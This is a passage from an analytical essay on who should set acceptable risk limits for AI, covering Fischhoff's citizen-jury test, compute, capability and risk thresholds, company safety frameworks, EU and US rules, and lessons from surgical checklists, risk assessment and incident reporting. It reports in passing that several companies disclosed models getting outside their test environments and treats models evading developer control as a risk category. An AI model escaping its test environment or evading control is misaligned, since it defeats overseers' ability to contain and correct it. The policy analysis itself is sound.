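Deliberation works best when the affected people are easy to find and there is time to talk to them. It would have been very hard to arrange for a secret wartime bomb, or for a product that reaches millions of people in dozens of countries within a week. A company can also send lawyers and scientists to every meeting, while a resident may have to take a day off work to attend. Deliberation improves the decision, but it doesn't settle who should make it if people still disagree at the end.

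### A test for each individual

Fischhoff proposes that a technology's benefits must outweigh its risks for every member of society. A small group of ordinary citizens, chosen at random like a jury, would work out which exchanges of risk and benefit are acceptable in general. Scientists would then estimate each technology's effects and check them against the jury's standard. Fischhoff prefers this to asking everyone, because there are too many technologies to consider and anyone with a veto could hold out for more money.

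In this check, analysts would first set aside people whose risk is too small to matter. For everyone else, they would ask whether the benefits justified the risk. If not, the company could lower the risk or pay compensation. Regulators could then adjust the result for fairness. For example, they might require a "poverty premium" so that a company couldn't save money by putting its plant in a poor town whose residents would accept less compensation.

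Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 neighbours to an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year and gives them nothing in return. If citizens valued preventing a death at $10 million, the factory would owe each neighbour $100 a year, or $100,000 in total. Most factories could afford that, and one that couldn't probably shouldn't operate. Experts would still estimate the risk, but citizens would decide how much money preventing a death is worth.

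The test is less useful when the risk is large or widespread. A neighbour who faced a 1 in 10 chance of death might refuse any payment. If a technology imposed the factory's risk on all eight billion people, compensation at the same price per person would total $800 billion a year, and no existing agency could collect or distribute it.

Fischhoff's approach also leaves some room for manipulation. He would ignore the wishes of people with unreasonable attitudes to risk, such as someone who risks malnutrition to avoid tiny traces of pesticide. That seems fair in an extreme case, but whoever defines "reasonable" could use the definition to exclude awkward objectors. Agencies would also decide which concerns the jury may legally consider, so officials would keep a good deal of power over the result.

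Future people are the hardest to include. Fischhoff suggests estimating a technology's costs and benefits for them too, or relying on living people's willingness to make sacrifices for others. Either approach could work for buried nuclear waste, which might harm people who will exist anyway. But if a disaster killed everyone, the people who would otherwise have been born could not receive compensation or have representatives on the jury.

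## Who sets the acceptable level for AI

A citizens' jury could decide how much danger people should accept from AI, but somebody would still have to turn its answer into a limit that developers can check their models against. Governments and companies have tried limits on the computing power used to train a model, on what the model can do, and on the harm it might cause. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but it is the least reliable indicator of harm.

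### Compute, ability and harm

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of very large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10^26 for its reporting rules, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. A developer can work out how many operations training will take before the model exists. But a small model trained on virus research could be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels, and better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that need a closer look.

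A capability threshold is more directly related to the danger. A company might decide, for example, to add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through the main steps of making a biological weapon. Testers can check for that ability, but the harm also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can access the model, and how well everyone else has prepared.

A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, it might forbid an AI model from raising the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 1,000. Nobody can observe that increase directly, so the developer needs a risk model, which traces how the AI's abilities could lead to harm.

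Suppose a regulator sets this limit and expects 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack. (All figures in this example are invented.) Each group has to get through three stages, and without AI its chances of completing them are 10%, 5% and 0.2%, so it succeeds 1 time in 100,000. Divided across 20 groups, the limit lets the model add 5 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success, raising it to 6 in 100,000. A model that doubled the chance of completing the first stage and tripled the chance of completing the second would reach that level. The developer can test whether novices improve that much with the model's help, and set its capability threshold just below that point.

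Safeguards fit into the same calculation. If filters stopped nine groups in ten from getting any help, the developer could release a model that helped the remaining groups ten times as much. But if there were 200 groups instead of 20, the permitted help per group would fall to a tenth, and the developer cannot learn the number of groups by testing the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

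### The case for limiting harm directly

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds mainly because they apply to the harms society cares about. A company that sets each capability threshold separately may accept much more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because it has no common unit for comparing them. A limit on deaths or damage provides that unit. It also commits the company in advance, before staff who have finished a model and want to release it can persuade themselves that almost any risk is acceptable. The limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so developers can replace them when they find better ones.

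The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, because few accidents have happened and even specialists have a poor understanding of why the systems fail. Another objection is that AI models are like electricity, whose suppliers we don't blame for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that a regulator can specify which harms count, for example by including deaths from an AI-assisted attack but leaving out jobs lost to automation. That is workable, though choosing which harms count is a value judgement.

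To prevent companies from producing conveniently low estimates, the paper suggests having a different assessor estimate each step. In the earlier example, one person would estimate the number of groups and three others would each estimate the chance of getting through one stage. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the total, but it doesn't help if the assessors share a bias. If each of the four estimates is half the true value, the final risk estimate will be one-sixteenth of the true value.

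Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not settle them. A company would use them to help choose its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it wouldn't automatically have to stop. It could even keep a capability threshold that looked too lax if the capability was very beneficial or the estimate seemed unreliable. This flexibility is sensible while the estimates are so poor, but it also lets a company ignore an estimate it dislikes, which is one reason to take seriously their view that regulators are the most legitimate body to set the limits.

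In 2024, three companies had published policies with capability thresholds, and regulators had not used them. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, and lawmakers in the EU and California had built such policies into their rules. The paper called AI systems evading human control a more speculative concern, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all since disclosed that models got outside their test environments, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Koessler and colleagues wanted data on near misses like these to improve the estimates. The incidents should help people estimate how often models break out, but they are much less informative about how often a breakout would kill anybody.

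### What companies have written down

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the 12 resulting policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a policy got 0% if it didn't mention the subject, 50% if it covered it moderately well, and 100% if it was exemplary. Vague wording such as "may consider" earned less than a firm promise. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two more checked them for consistency. The team then averaged the scores, giving more weight to the criteria it considered more important.

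Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54%. Scores were lower for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a likelihood combined with a severity, and none documented how it had set that tolerance. Nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input.

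These scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one with a well-written policy. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The researchers also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The exact ranking therefore doesn't mean much. But the finding that likelihoods are missing doesn't depend on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a policy contains such a figure.

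### Marginal risk and the missing baseline

OpenAI judges its safeguards by marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what rivals already offer, and other companies have written similar policies. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored had a clause like OpenAI's, and Meta's policy applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure the increase in risk where a danger such as cyberattacks already exists. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But they warn that it's often unclear which baseline to use.

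Suppose two companies have equally capable models. With safeguards on both, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%. If one company drops its safeguards, the chance rises to 3%, and if both do, it rises to 3.1%, because attackers need only one unprotected model. Each company expects the other to drop its safeguards and calculates that doing the same would add only 0.1 percentage points. Both drop them, and the risk rises by 2.1 points, although the increases they calculated add up to only 0.2 points.

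Total risk can also rise gradually. If companies' rules allow each new model to add 0.2 percentage points to the risk from models already on sale, ten releases can raise the total from 1% to 3% without any company breaking its rule.

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's actions. Here each company could truthfully say that the harm probably would have happened anyway. American courts have faced this problem when two fires merged and burned down a house, and have often held both people who started them responsible. A regulator could avoid the problem by measuring the risk of every release against a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, or by limiting the total risk and dividing it among the companies. Both methods require someone with authority over all the companies, which is a strong argument against letting each company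 set its own limit.

### The European Union

Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk and reduce it. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Each company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the code doesn't set a level. The company explains why its criteria are suitable and sends its policy to the EU's AI Office. The criteria must include tiers of risk defined at least partly by what a model can do, and the company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

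The company therefore makes the first proposal, and the regulator can challenge it. The Act lets the Commission demand further safeguards, or restrict or recall a model. In British nuclear regulation the operator also argues its own case, but the regulator has published an upper limit of 1 in 10,000. The EU has no equivalent for AI, so an official who thinks a company's criteria are too lax has no agreed number to cite.

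Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found the same gap in American and Chinese rules. They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which it applies, and that testers then check whether a system stays below it. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, for which failure is fairly easy to define. The method is harder to apply to chatbots. Levy and Perl cite evidence that trivial changes of wording make leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. The method also covers only accidental failures, not those caused by a person who keeps rewording a request for help with a weapon until something works. Separating the two jobs would still be useful, because testers could no longer quietly relax the limit when a system failed to meet it.

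### The United States

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety policy that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy. This gives companies a reason to follow their policies, but also to promise less in them.

The federal government has relied on agreements. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced that several leading developers would give it access to models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. An executive order in June formalized early access but kept it voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had refused to sign an earlier version because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

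This arrangement may not be fully voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. Lawfare calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. The executive branch can evidently stop a model, but developers can't look up how much risk would lead it to do so.

On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding",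 while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The auditor would assess whether a company's controls work, but the company would still decide how much remaining risk to accept.

### When could the government block a model?

The FRONTIER Act, a more demanding proposal, has been before Congress since July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its bipartisan sponsors want national standards instead of different rules in each state.

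Anthropic has been circulating a rival draft, which leaked in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

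The department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

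A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary orders, and after June Anthropic has an obvious reason to want one. The draft's use of the word "imminent" is harder to defend. A model with a 1% chance of killing a million people over the next few years would cause 10,000 deaths on average, but a judge might reasonably find that the harm was not imminent. A nearly certain cyberattack next week that cost $1.1 billion would easily qualify. The draft defines the size of the harm precisely but leaves its likelihood vague, although likelihood is what the two sides would be arguing about in court.

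Hashim also criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would require licences. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, and it would override state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a broader power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

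A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Judges and juries would then decide what level of care was reasonable, but only after somebody had been hurt.

### Putting numbers on it

The figures that companies have proposed so far mostly describe how bad a disaster would have to be.

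| Where the figure appears | People harmed | Damage | Likelihood allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | No "imminent" risk |
| xAI's policy | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| OpenAI's policy | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

None of these is a risk threshold, because none includes a likelihood. A rule against any chance of killing 100 people would, if applied literally, forbid almost every large technology.

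A regulator could adapt a risk limit from an older industry. Koessler and colleagues cite British limits on transporting dangerous substances, which treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable and a 1 in a million chance as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. If each of five AI developers had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing such a disaster, the combined chance would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. If each had a 1 in a billion chance, it would be about 1 in 200 million.

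No AI developer could produce good evidence that its risk was below 1 in a billion. If a regulator insisted on the Swiss figure, it would have to ban the models or accept estimates that nobody should believe. Developers might have some evidence about whether they meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, but that doesn't make it the right level. A frontier model might help to cure diseases and might also harm people on every continent, whereas a tunnel serves one valley. Koessler and colleagues think AI's benefits may be so unusual that regulators will need a cost-benefit analysis instead of a number borrowed from another field.

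### What the experts wanted in 2024

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists who should set these thresholds. They invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, most of them from an expert network run by the OECD (an organisation of mainly rich countries), and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and about 127 people answered those on who should set thresholds.

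| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of several groups | 1.08 |

The two options that left companies in sole charge, at least for now, were the least popular of all 98 statements, although they came closest to how companies were choosing their thresholds at the time. Participants also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54).

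The support for panels is less informative than it looks. The proposed panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected, so almost every participant could expect their own group to have a seat. The statement also didn't specify who would decide if panel members disagreed. Asked whose advice should count, participants rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43) and the general public lowest (0.66), but about a quarter of those who gave their sector were academics.

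Participants were lukewarm about every method of choosing a risk threshold. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. Inferring the limit from risks people take in everyday life, as Starr did, scored −0.02. The average was exactly zero on whether a company should be forbidden to release any system that exceeds a risk threshold. These responses predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

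The researchers also held a public consultation, but only 45 people took part. They announced it on the OECD's AI website, by email and on LinkedIn, and nearly everyone had to log in to answer open questions about topics such as compute thresholds. At least three participants had also answered the expert survey. The consultation was useful for collecting objections that the survey had missed, but we can't use it to judge how much AI risk ordinary people would accept.

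### Comparing the possible deciders

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each body could set an acceptable level of risk for AI.

| Decider | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Best on its own model, poor on attackers | Weak, since it profits from release | Days | Weak, since outsiders didn't choose it |
| Regulator | Good if it can inspect models and hire specialists | Better against companies than against politicians | Weeks or months | Good if a law defines its task |
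| Legislature | General, with outside advice | Open to lobbying | Often years | Strongest, within its own country |
| Court | Limited to the evidence each side brings | Strong | Days for an urgent order, years for a lawsuit | Good for applying a limit, weaker for inventing one |
| Citizens' panel | Little at first, more after briefings | Strong if chosen at random | Months | Good on values, but it has no power to enforce |

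A company knows its own model well, which is a good reason to let it make the first estimate of the model's risk. That knowledge doesn't justify letting the company choose the limit on risk, because the people who know the model best also have the most to gain from releasing it. Like experts in any field, they also can't work out from their knowledge alone how much danger other people should accept.

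A legislature seems best placed to choose the limit itself, perhaps after a citizens' panel has considered it. The usual objection is that AI changes too fast for legislation. This is a serious problem for a law that lists dangerous abilities or sets a threshold number of training operations, because a new model can make an old test useless within months. It is much less serious for a law that limits deaths, because the loss of 1,000 lives is just as bad however much AI changes.

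A regulator could then turn the limit into tests, much as the NRC's staff turned its safety goals into figures for reactor damage, and update the tests as models improve. It would also see every company's models, so it could add up risks that each company counts separately. But a president can change a regulator's priorities quickly, as the NRC's radiation proposal shows, and a limit written into law would be harder to change.

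Courts would be more useful for checking that the regulator had followed the law than for judging a model's abilities from scratch. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge with no technical staff would have to decide whether a model could escape its developer's control, without giving the evaluators' findings any special weight. Judges regularly handle complicated evidence, but it rarely concerns a system that its makers don't fully understand.

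None of these bodies would represent everyone at risk. Koessler and colleagues think a limit on AI risk may have to count harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models globally and a cyberattack can hit any country. Congress could pass a law that gave a death in Kenya the same weight as one in California, but Kenyans would have no say in how many deaths it allowed.

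## When a safety practice works outside the field that made it

Whoever sets the limit on AI risk, someone will have to find ways to meet it, and many people would start by copying an older industry. They might copy a number, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, or a method, such as a checklist or a fault tree. People also propose copying institutions, such as an independent accident investigator, and attitudes, such as pilots' willingness to report their own mistakes.

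A numerical risk limit is the easiest safety practice to copy from another field and the hardest to justify, because it makes sense only if the two fields have similar benefits, alternatives and ways of measuring exposure. A method needs trained people and a system that behaves consistently. An institution needs legal powers, money, skilled staff and some independence from the companies it oversees. An attitude needs trust, which can't be created by a rule. A hospital can require nurses to report mistakes, but a nurse who expects punishment will leave out the most useful details.

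A safety practice copied on its own may not work, because safety practices depend on each other. An airline's reporting form is useful only if pilots fill it in honestly and somebody competent investigates what they write.

### The argument from analogy

The case for copying a practice usually has this form:

- The old field and the new field share feature F.
- Practice P worked in the old field because of F.
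- So P will work in the new field.

Checklists might work in surgery as well as aviation because skilled people under pressure forget routine steps, which is true of both pilots and surgeons. Flying with checklists is very safe, but it is much harder to establish how much of that safety comes from the checklists. Airlines adopted them in the same decades as jet engines, radar and flight simulators, and nobody ran a trial in which half the crews flew without them.

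Checklists may also work in aviation for a reason that has little to do with forgetting. Macrae and Stewart (2019), in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, point out that other industries train people to work as a team before giving them a checklist to use together. Hospitals often hope that the checklist will create the team. If checklists work in cockpits because of the earlier training, the fact that surgeons also forget things is not a reason to expect them to work in surgery.

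Even if both premises are true, the new field may lack something else that the practice needs. An analogy is therefore a good reason to try a practice, but not to make everyone adopt it. Once somebody has tested the practice in the new field, the analogy hardly matters. In *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation*, Rogers (2011), an anaesthetist who also teaches flying, can consistently call the comparison between giving an anaesthetic and flying an aircraft "dubious" and accept that the surgical checklist is generally welcome.

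### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items guard against a particular error, such as operating on the wrong part of the body or leaving a sponge inside the patient. Others make people talk to each other. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes what could go wrong.

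Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, four in rich countries and four in poorer ones. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist, which took between a week and a month, and 3,955 afterwards. Hospitals around the world soon adopted it. Starting in July 2010, Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after.

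| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Support for staff | Local leader, training, visits from researchers | Guidance, but no compulsory team training |

The declines were statistically significant in the eight hospitals but not in Ontario. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, the surgeon Atul Gawande suspects that many Ontario teams didn't use the checklist. He helped develop it, so he has a stake in the answer, but his suspicion is reasonable. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. But British hospitals had also reported almost universal use, and observers there found staff following the critical steps in only 9% of cases.

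Gawande also thinks the Ontario study was too small to detect a real benefit. Its results fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it could easily have missed a 10% fall, though it is very unlikely to have missed a 50% fall.

Another possibility is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. A fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which patients almost always survive, and the overall death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals in the first study achieved with it. But among patients who stayed in hospital, Ontario's death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly above the first study's starting rate, and it fell only to 1.58%.

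The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a reply to their critics, Urbach and colleagues note that earlier research suggested even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, and staff may take more care when they know researchers are studying them. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could well have been due to chance.

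They also warn that teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, so a study that counts only patients who received it will leave out many of those most likely to die. That is a fair criticism of some studies, but Haynes and colleagues enrolled every eligible patient in turn.

The hospital-by-hospital results make it hard to say why the checklist helped. At one hospital, staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, almost entirely because fewer wounds became infected. Staff there gave antibiotics at the right time to 30% of patients before the checklist and 96% after it. Better-timed antibiotics are the obvious explanation for the second hospital's improvement, but the first hospital's might be due to better communication,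 closer attention or luck. A hospital that already gave antibiotics on time could copy the checklist perfectly and get none of the second hospital's benefit.

Later results are mixed, but mostly encouraging where hospitals put in more effort. Gawande cites an 18% fall in deaths at 74 American veterans' hospitals that gave their surgical teams a day of training. Deaths also fell by 7% at 34 veterans' hospitals that hadn't yet had the training, so the training's effect was probably smaller than 18%. In Scotland, where every hospital had local champions and continuing support, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths associated with the checklist, with no similar trend among other patients. The checklist was part of a larger national safety programme, which may explain some of the fall. A randomised trial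 in two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, found a large fall in complications, but the fall in deaths wasn't statistically significant. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent pattern.

A hospital checklist probably prevents some deaths where staff work hard at using it, though fewer than the first study suggested. Requiring hospitals to report that they use one may achieve very little.

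### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment uses fault trees and event trees to estimate how often each kind of accident will happen and how bad it will be. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The nuclear power industry then expanded the method into a full assessment of a reactor. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

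Reviewers thought the study badly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The Three Mile Island accident followed two months later, when a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on a large pipe suddenly breaking, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. So the method had drawn attention to the right kind of accident, even though there was little reason to trust its numbers.

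The NRC's interest revived, and in 1988 it asked every American nuclear plant to look for its weak points in this way. The plants identified hundreds of possible improvements. Serious incidents at US reactors became much rarer over the following decade, but operators were also improving their training and sharing more information about faults, so it is hard to say how much the method contributed.

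NASA had tried similar calculations during the Apollo programme. One contractor estimated the chance of landing people on the Moon and returning them safely at below 5%, and NASA largely gave up on such figures. It relied instead on lists of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, but these lists didn't include the likelihood of each failure. After the Challenger accident, outside reviewers urged NASA to estimate probabilities again, and by 1995 a full assessment put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 130 per flight.

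NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The 1995 estimate was much closer to the actual rate than the managers' 1 in 100,000, but no better than the 1 in 100 that many engineers had given Feynman without the method. However, the assessment also ranked the dangers, and managers couldn't dismiss an official calculation as easily as an engineer's opinion. NASA later used the method to reassess the whole programme, and put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last. If that is right, even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early flights.

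Better estimates didn't always lead to safer decisions. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck completed an assessment of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles for NASA, and identified insulation falling from the fuel tank as one threat to them. In 2003 a piece of that insulation broke a different part of the heat shield, on Columbia's wing, and all seven astronauts died. NASA had seen insulation hit shuttles many times and had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem.

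NASA also had less failure data to use with the method. Nuclear plants contain thousands of similar pumps and valves, and operators record their failures over many years. NASA had only a few shuttles and kept changing their parts, so its analysts had to rely more on judgement.

### Incident reporting in hospitals

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

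The FAA set up a national reporting system in response. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run the system since 1976. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* sets out two assumptions behind such systems: that many near misses usually precede a serious accident and share its causes, and that witnesses know details that everyone would otherwise soon forget.

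Many hospitals adopted incident reporting after an influential 1999 American report on medical errors. *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argues that they copied the wrong part of the airlines' system. In an airline, an independent safety team reads the reports, investigates the surprising ones and makes managers account for what they fixed. In many hospitals, staff report to their own boss, and managers treat a growing number of reports as a success. By 2019 England was collecting over two million reports a year. If investigators could properly examine 2,000 of them, they would cover about one in a thousand. About a fifth of the reports Macrae discusses concerned patients' falls, which hospitals could count in other ways.

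In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm that care caused to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, puts the share captured at about half, but it also counts events that hospitals found by other kinds of monitoring. Hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 events they had captured, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Combined with the capture rate of about half, this means that fewer than one harmful event in five led to an investigation.

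Patients don't seem to have become much safer either. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. Harm might have increased without incident reporting, so these figures don't prove it useless. But *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* notes a significant lack of data showing that reporting has improved care, and few doctors take part.

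In 2005 Congress tried to copy the confidentiality of aviation's system by creating organisations to which hospitals could send safety data under legal protection. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concludes that these have helped some hospitals but have fallen short nationally, partly because hospitals still aren't sure the protection would hold. England instead copied transport investigators, setting up a national body in 2017 to study serious risks to patients without assigning blame. Macrae and Stewart describe it favourably, but both had worked there. The body seems a more promising model than another reporting form because it supplies the investigations that hospitals had left out, but there is not yet evidence here that it has reduced harm.

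### Conditions for a successful transfer

People often explain aviation's success by features that another field may lack. These cases support some of the explanations better than others.

Frequent, visible failures make it easier to find out whether a copied practice works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of a 1.5% death rate, researchers need about 3,100 patients before the change and 3,100 after. To detect a halving of a one-in-a-million risk per flight, they would need about 47 million flights in each period. But frequent failures don't make the practice work. Reporting has achieved little in hospitals, even though they harm patients far more often than airlines harm passengers. When disasters are rare, engineers need smaller failures to learn from, such as those of a reactor's pumps and valves.

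There is good evidence that stable designs matter, much of it from aviation. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, describe the industry's standard remedies as "cumulative scar tissue" from past accidents, which may not protect against a new kind of failure. Boeing's 787 had new lithium-ion batteries, and two of them caught fire soon after the aircraft entered service. The industry, the regulator and the methods were the same as before, but the technology had changed. If a practice can fail when one manufacturer moves to a new battery, it may well fail when another industry adopts it. Hospitals have a related problem, since around 20% of operations start with some equipment missing. A checklist can reveal what is missing, but the hospital still needs a reliable way to supply it.

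People plausibly take more care when they share the danger, as pilots do and surgeons don't, but none of these cases tests that idea. Anaesthesia became much safer in the late twentieth century, partly through simulator training and better monitoring, although anaesthetists don't share their patients' danger. Drivers still speed, although they share the danger of a crash. The engineers and managers who design an airliner are not usually on board when it fails.

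A shared interest in the field's reputation has somewhat more support. McCormick and colleagues think it explains why aircraft makers help accident investigators so openly, even when the investigators publish details that a company would rather keep private. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a joint body to inspect each other's plants, because another accident anywhere could have closed them all. Patients, however, rarely avoid their local hospital because of a death in another city. A shared reputation also isn't always enough. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission wanted the offshore oil industry to create a similar body, independent of its main lobby group, but the industry created one inside that group.

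A regulator with technical staff can find out whether a company is using a practice or only claiming to. The NRC keeps its own risk models of American reactors, so its staff can check an operator's calculations, while Ontario's health ministry relied on figures from the hospitals. The FAA also had technical staff, but they didn't examine the 737 MAX's new software closely until after the first crash. The evidence that someone competent should check is stronger than the evidence that it should be a regulator. In Scotland, for example, a national programme tracked how hospitals used the checklist and helped those that struggled.

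## Which aviation practices could serve AI

Aviation's numerical limit on failures is its most precise safety practice and probably the hardest to apply to AI.

### A numerical failure target

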